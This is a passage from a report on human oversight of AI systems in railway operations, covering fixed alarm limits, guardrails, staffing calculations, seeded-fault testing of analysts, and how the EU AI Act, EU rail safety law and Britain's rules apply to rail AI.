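A brief search found no published account of a railway following all these steps. Alstom's trials on working railways came close, but the researchers didn't compare the warnings with later failures. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend a similar progression for GridOptions, in which operators keep full control until the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

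### Limits that a model cannot override

A railway can also keep a simple safeguard that works regardless of the model's output. The interlocking already provides one for dispatching software. For bearings, it would be a fixed temperature limit that always triggers an alarm. The model may add warnings below the limit, but it can't cancel the alarm when the temperature exceeds it.

A fixed limit on a sensor's readings protects against a model that is wrong because of new equipment, unusual weather or missing data, such as the train's identity in Singapore. If the model uses the same sensor, the limit doesn't protect against that sensor's faults. It wouldn't have helped at Salem, where the sensor measured too low a temperature.

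The other objection is that a railway may have bought the model to reduce false alarms. With a fixed limit, it can't use the model to silence alarms on healthy bearings heated by the sun. It can still use the model to decide which alarm to check first, or it can raise the limit after a trial shows that this is safe. Engineers should decide whether to raise the limit for the whole fleet, rather than leaving it to a model for one train at a time.

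EDPS recommends guardrails that halt a system or change what it does when conditions are outside its competence, and that alert the operator. It warns that systems often can't detect their own limits. Simple rules are therefore safer than relying on the model's confidence. A bearing model could withhold its score if the train's identity is missing, the air is hotter than on any day in its training data, or the bearing is of a new type. The screen should then show "no forecast", because staff could take a blank space to mean that the bearing is healthy.

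### Staffing, training and authority

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the system's decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. In railway accidents, staff have lacked each of the first three. At New Castle, the alarm never came through the cab speakers. In Singapore, the console didn't identify the train. Even if an analyst at the Norfolk Southern help desk had seen the Salem alert, the analyst would have been required only to keep watching.

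According to EDPS, whether the fourth condition is met depends largely on management. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices. But managers set targets that rewarded staff for processing notices quickly, and many notices went out without proper review. A controller whose manager judges her by punctuality has a similar reason not to stop a train.

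Formal authority to override a system may not be enough. Polish employment advisers could override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. A railway that wants controllers to stop trains has to protect those who stop a train that turns out to have no fault. When a controller misses an alarm, EDPS would have investigators ask why the system produced so many alarms.

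Training should cover the system's limits and past mistakes as well as how to operate it. The EDPS cites research showing that automation bias can decrease when trainees see the system fail. A simulator session might include a recommendation based on the wrong train position, so that dispatchers learn what such an error looks like.

Staff should treat each unexplained warning as true until someone has evidence that it is false, and each recurring fault should have a named person responsible for fixing it by a set date. Otherwise people learn to ignore the fault, as they did with Singapore's unidentified trains.

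The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) from Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, offers a way to include such measures in the business case for automatic train operation. Its model links risks such as loss of vigilance, loss of skill and over-reliance to their effects on the business, and sets out how treating them would affect costs and benefits. Railways can also use RSSB's AI Change Toolkit, described in *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail*, to assess the risks of an AI system before introducing it.

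### How many people the warnings need

A railway can find out whether its oversight is possible with a short calculation:

minutes of work per hour = warnings per hour × minutes per check.

One analyst can't check 20 warnings an hour if each check takes 4 minutes, because that is 80 minutes of work.

A workload below 60 minutes can still be too much because warnings come in clusters. If they arrive at random and the length of the checks varies widely, the average wait before a check starts is

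minutes per check × load / (1 − load),

where the load is the share of each hour taken up by checks. For one analyst and an average check of 4 minutes, this gives:

| Warnings per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| 12 | 48 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 56 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 20 | 80 minutes | grows without limit |

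At 75 km/h, a train covers the 31 km from Salem to East Palestine in about 25 minutes. With 12 warnings an hour, the wait and check would take 20 of those minutes on average, and longer for many warnings.

At 12 warnings an hour, a second analyst would cut the average wait from 16 minutes to less than one. With only one analyst, software that collects the bearing's history in advance would cut the wait to 1.3 minutes by shortening each check from 4 minutes to 2. Both seem better than raising the threshold, which reduces warnings but misses more failures. Handling the most dangerous warnings first also helps, as long as the ranking is right.

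The calculation leaves out breaks and other duties, so a real desk would need more people than these figures suggest.

### Testing whether oversight works

Airports test their X-ray operators with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs among the real bags. The operator finds out immediately whether she caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this kind of test for other automated systems.

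A railway could seed faults by adding recordings of past failures to an analyst's queue. Three kinds of test case would be useful. A real fault with a correct warning tests whether the analyst ignores good advice. A real fault that the model rates as healthy tests whether she relies on the absence of a warning. A healthy bearing with a confident false warning tests whether she accepts bad advice.

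If an analyst catches 17 of 20 seeded faults, her measured rate is 85%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Railways should therefore combine results from many shifts, which also makes the test less threatening to individuals. Seeding makes faults more common than usual, so people may be more alert during tests than in normal work. Worse, someone may dismiss a real alarm as a test. Staff should respond to every alarm as if it were real, and the software should identify a test only after they respond, but before any order reaches a train.

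Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the program's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that the program is good or that officers don't question it. Suppose a dispatching program chooses between two train orders and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Two dispatchers each override it in 5 of those cases, a rate of 5%. One corrects 5 mistakes, so 85 decisions are right. The other overrules 5 good recommendations, so only 75 are right. To tell the two dispatchers apart, the railway has to replay the overrides in a simulator and estimate the delay under each train order.

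Response times can show that a check didn't happen. If the evidence takes two minutes to read, an analyst who clears an alarm in five seconds can't have read it. Average response times are misleading. Nine responses after two minutes and one after an hour average under eight minutes, but the one after an hour could end in a derailment. It is more useful to report how many responses came after the deadline for deciding.

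EDPS also discusses checking a sample of decisions afterwards. If analysts dismiss 1,000 alarms and 5 of them are real, a random check of 5% has only about a 23% chance of finding even one of the 5. The sample should therefore include more cases with missing data, high readings or quick dismissals. Later checks can help improve the system, but they come too late to protect passengers on a train that has already derailed.

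### A hot bearing on an unidentified train

Suppose a detector on a metro measures 110°C on an axle box, above the alarm limit of 90°C. The radio reader has failed to identify the train, and most alarms of this kind have been false.

The fixed temperature limit triggers an alarm even without the train's identity. The learned model needs the identity to look up the bearing's history, so its guardrail makes it show "no forecast" instead of a low score. Software suggests which train it was by comparing the time and place of the reading with the signalling records. A defeater on the screen reminds the controller that a separate sensor measured the temperature.

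She sees three options: hold the train at the next station and check the axle box, send it to the depot empty at low speed, or leave it in service until it passes the detector again in two hours. The next station is three minutes away. If she doesn't answer within two minutes, the signaller holds the train there by default. She has the authority to take the train out of service without asking anyone.

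This rule can be worthwhile despite the false alarms. Suppose only 1 in 20 unidentified alarms is real, and withdrawing a train costs €10,000. Finding each real case then costs €200,000 on average. If one in ten of those bearings would otherwise cause a derailment, the rule saves money when a derailment costs more than €2 million. Damage to a few kilometres of metro track and days of closure could easily cost more than that, even without counting the risk to passengers.

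Among the other proposals, a reflection machine would add little because it would use time that the controller doesn't have. Joint learning could do harm, because controllers have repeatedly dismissed these alarms and software that learned from past shifts might start ranking them last.

Whatever the check finds, a named engineer is responsible for repairing the failed reader by a set date. A few weeks later, a supervisor can send the desk an old high reading with the identity removed and time how long the controller takes to order the train held.

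## What do laws and standards require?

Two bodies of law apply to AI on European railways. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Rail safety law is older and applies to any change that could affect safety, whether or not it involves AI. For now, nearly all the practical duties on railways come from rail safety law.

### How the AI Act reaches a railway

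The Act leaves out software that only applies rules written by people, so it doesn't cover a hot-bearing detector with a fixed limit. It's less clear whether the Act covers programs that search for the best order of trains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and includes a category for AI "based on search and optimisation", so a railway can't assume that these programs are exempt.

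An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't mention railways, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft EU guidelines, the entry also applies only to organisations designated as critical entities. A railway can be designated, but rail traffic is still not on the list. Some cases are unclear, such as AI that controls a level crossing, which also affects road traffic.

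The other route, in Article 6(1), is through product law. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an independent assessment of the product before it goes on the market.

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight apply directly. The rail interoperability directive (2016/797), which governs the technical compatibility of trains, track and signalling, is in Section B. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the Omnibus limits the Act to Article 6(1), Article 60a on testing, Articles 102 to 112 and, in certain cases, some provisions on supervised trials. None of these imposes the usual high-risk requirements on a railway or its supplier.

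Those requirements can apply to rail products only through new rail rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 106*, a page with the amended text, the Commission must take them "into account" when it adopts rail specifications about AI safety components. There is no deadline for rail, but for machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B, the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the Act's requirements, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For rail and the other Section B products, the European Union expects equivalent requirements only "in due course".

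An AI system in a train could therefore be high-risk in law without any of the Act's high-risk duties applying to it. Read literally, the Act even imposes fewer duties for such a system than for an ordinary AI tool. Article 4 requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, but it isn't among the articles that apply to high-risk systems in Section B products.

The interoperability directive also excludes metros and trams. It wouldn't cover the Porto metro's compressor model, for example, although another product law might.

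### What counts as a safety component

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider sets the purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A railway that builds a model for its own use is the provider, so it decides the purpose. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or user assistance isn't a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is.

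The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the definition to products. They list detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could cause physical harm. They also count missed failures, false alarms and drift as possible malfunctions. A system that predicts bearing failures closely fits this description.

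The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, by contrast, puts predictive maintenance for roads outside the high-risk category, calling it "only one measure that is precautionary in nature" among other safeguards. It also excludes predictive maintenance for gas pipelines where the existing safety systems keep working independently. The two texts interpret different parts of the Act, and the infrastructure category requires a system to have a more direct protective role. Even so, a supplier could cite the infrastructure page to dispute a high-risk label that a regulator had based on the other text.

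Neither text settles the matter. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May, before the Omnibus amended the definition, and its infrastructure page still referred to draft guidelines in early September. The guidelines aren't binding in any case, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

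### A dispatching adviser, a bearing predictor and a track-inspection system

These are the likely results for three kinds of rail AI:

| System | Safety component? | Part of a product that needs independent assessment? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching adviser | Usually not | Usually not | Not high-risk |
| Bearing-failure predictor built into a train | Yes | Yes | High-risk, with duties only through rail rules |
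| Bearing-failure predictor on an operator's server | Probably | Unclear | Unsettled |
| AI track-inspection system | Probably | Unclear | Unsettled |

A program that recommends the order of trains to reduce delay is meant to improve efficiency, and the interlocking normally prevents bad advice from endangering anyone. Under the directive, traffic management is also a matter of operating procedures and does not need the independent certification required for trains, track and signalling. The legal position could change on a line without signals, where a dispatcher's instructions keep trains apart, or if the program told track crews when the line was safe to enter.

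If the manufacturer builds the bearing predictor into the train, the model is part of a vehicle that needs independent assessment. Nobody has yet decided whether the same model is part of the train if an operator runs it in an office, on readings from trackside detectors. The European Commission writes that an add-on or a remote service can still be high-risk, but only if the model is intended as part of the product.

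It is also unclear whether a track-inspection system is a safety component, because a safety component must perform its safety function for the product it belongs to. Cameras on a passenger train protect the track and the trains that follow, so they are hard to describe as a safety component of the train that carries them. They might instead be part of the infrastructure, or just an inspector's tool. If the system counted as machinery, the new machinery rules might cover it.

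### What Article 14 would demand

Article 14, on human oversight, would require the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
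- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build some into the software and leave others for the user to put in place.

For a bearing-alarm desk, these requirements would support several of the measures in the previous section, such as showing which readings are missing, but they would do less about missed failures. Stopping a bearing predictor also just removes its warnings, whereas stopping a program that sets routes leaves the signaller in charge.

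Article 14 mainly concerns the design of the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A better screen wouldn't have given the analyst at Norfolk Southern's help desk that authority. But Article 106 refers only to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, which doesn't include Article 26. New rail specifications could therefore require a good interface without requiring that the person using it has the authority to act.

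### The dates after the Omnibus

The European Union set these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account in new rail specifications |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk provisions for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

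The Omnibus delayed the Annex III date by 16 months and the product date by 12, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before these dates, except those for public authorities, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. If it does, owners of older systems would have a reason not to retrain them, even after the railway had changed.

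Article 60a lets EU countries allow tests of high-risk Section B systems in real-world conditions, provided they first notify the Commission of the testing framework. That would provide a legal basis for testing a rail model against the Act's requirements before any rail specification includes them.

### Rail safety law applies with or without AI

The EU's common safety method for risk assessment, in Regulation 402/2013, applies when a railway or supplier makes a technical, operational or organisational change. If a railway wants to inspect bearings half as often because a model now predicts their failures, it must decide whether the change is significant, because the inspection interval affects safety. It considers the consequences of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether the change can be monitored and reversed, and whether recent smaller changes add up to a significant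 one.

If the change is significant, the railway defines the system, identifies the hazards and shows that it controls each one. It can do this by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then reviews the work. If the railway decides that the change isn't significant, it only has to document its reasons.

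The first two methods are difficult to apply to a learned model because there are few accepted codes or proven systems to compare it with. Direct estimation has demanding targets. The usual limit is one technical failure in 10 million operating hours if the failure could lead directly to an accident that kills at least one person, and one in a billion hours if the accident could kill many people.

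To show with 95% confidence that a system meets a target for dangerous failures, a test must run without one for about three times the target interval between them. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need about six years to demonstrate an interval of 10 million hours, and about 600 years to demonstrate one of a billion hours. A trial can't run that long on a model that engineers retrain every few months. The practical solution is to keep an independent safeguard, such as a fixed temperature limit, so that a fault the model misses doesn't lead directly to an accident.

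Before a vehicle runs on the network, it must also have an entity in charge of maintenance, which is responsible for keeping it safe to operate. This may be the train company, the vehicle's owner or a specialist firm. The entity manages the maintenance system, develops the maintenance plan, decides when to take vehicles out of service and ensures that workshops do the work. It can contract out everything except the management but remains responsible for the result.

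If a supplier's model rates a bearing as healthy and the entity leaves it in service, the entity can't transfer responsibility to the supplier. It would also need evidence to justify a longer overhaul interval, and SMRT in Singapore lacked that evidence. For track and signalling, the infrastructure manager has similar responsibilities under its own safety management system.

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, replaced separate standards for signalling and on-board software in 2023. It requires more rigorous development for software with a larger role in safety. Developers normally trace each function back to a written requirement and test it. They can do this for the code that runs a neural network, but not for the thousands of weights the network learned from data. A brief search found no public account of what EN 50716 says about machine learning, so it is unclear whether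 the standard addresses this problem.

The classification can also become outdated. A railway may reasonably give maintenance advice software the lowest safety level while every inspection continues. If the railway later cuts inspections because of the software, safety depends more on the software, and it needs a new assessment.

### Britain's choice to adapt existing rules

Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Its rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, published its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* on 29 May 2026, in reply to three ministers who had asked how it would enable AI to support economic growth. The regulator chose to apply existing safety law rather than write rules for AI, and states that its role is "not to regulate AI itself".

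The main law is the safety regulations known as ROGS. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Our Health and Safety policy, strategy and statutory work*, operators must maintain a safety management system and hold a safety certificate or authorisation. ROGS covers metros and trams as well as main lines, so it is broader than the EU's interoperability directive. ROGS applies whether or not a program counts as AI, which is an advantage because many rail accidents have involved simpler systems.

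A maintenance manager can't tell from general duties how much evidence a model needs. A review of ROGS found that the industry had low awareness of existing standards and guidance. The regulator plans to publish updated guidance between October and December 2026 on how ROGS and Britain's version of the common safety method apply to AI. It also plans to report by the end of March 2027 on AI in the approval of trains and infrastructure, and on whether supervised trials of new approaches would help.

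In its work on approvals, the Office of Rail and Road will consider AI that helps applicants produce evidence, AI that helps assessment bodies evaluate it, and AI that supports its own review. If all three used similar models, they could make the same mistakes, and the three checks would provide little more protection than one.

In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road promised a Digital Safety Strategy, the first item due, by the end of September 2026, together with a chapter on the main risks. The strategy's intended message is that companies should manage digital risks, including those from AI, in the same way as other safety risks, and that manufacturers and operators should cooperate more. A brief search found no published copy, though the strategy may have appeared.

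### China, Ireland and the United States

China's rail regulator also proposes a national system for evaluating the safety and risks of AI on railways in its October 2026 technology plan, 张 reports. A national evaluation body could test suppliers' models on data that wasn't used to develop the models, which would address many of the weaknesses in published studies. In the brief report, 张 doesn't say who would run the tests, which systems would need them, or whether a failed test would keep a model out of service.

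The AI Act applies unevenly to transport. In Ireland, the rail regulator (CRR) already supervises AI in cableways, whose product law is listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. For rail, CRR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mentions only preparations for possible wider responsibilities. The United States has no comparable general AI law and no federal rule on bearing detectors, and it has used a waiver to allow fewer visual track inspections.

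### Advice that staff treat as a decision

The European Commission's draft guidance tends not to classify systems as high-risk if they only advise people. Its infrastructure page describes a system that warns an electricity control centre of coming outages, which isn't high-risk partly because it only adds to the operator's options. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the grid. It accepts that a malfunction could mislead staff and affect the electricity supply, but says the link to harm isn't direct. Yet a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. A railway supplier would struggle to tell from these examples whether its own warning system is high-risk.

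The exclusion makes sense if staff check the advice. If an inspector relies on the lack of an alert from the model, as in the earlier example, the share of faults that both miss can quadruple. A classification based on the software and its stated purpose would be the same in both cases.

The Commission's reason for excluding predictive maintenance is also fragile because it depends on other safeguards remaining in place, and railways often buy these systems to reduce inspections. Once a railway removes the other safeguards, the model's failure could endanger people, and the system should then qualify as a safety component whatever the supplier calls it. The supplier may not know that the inspections have stopped.

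Rail safety law is better suited to this problem because it applies to changes in how a railway works. If a railway cuts inspections, somebody has to assess the change, although the railway itself first judges whether it is significant. A gradual loss of attention is much harder to catch because nobody proposes or records it.

A railway could close part of this gap by listing, before staff see a model's output, the existing checks they must keep making without relying on it. It could then test those checks with seeded faults. If inspectors begin to miss the same faults as the model, the railway should reassess the model as a safety system, even if its contract describes it as advisory.
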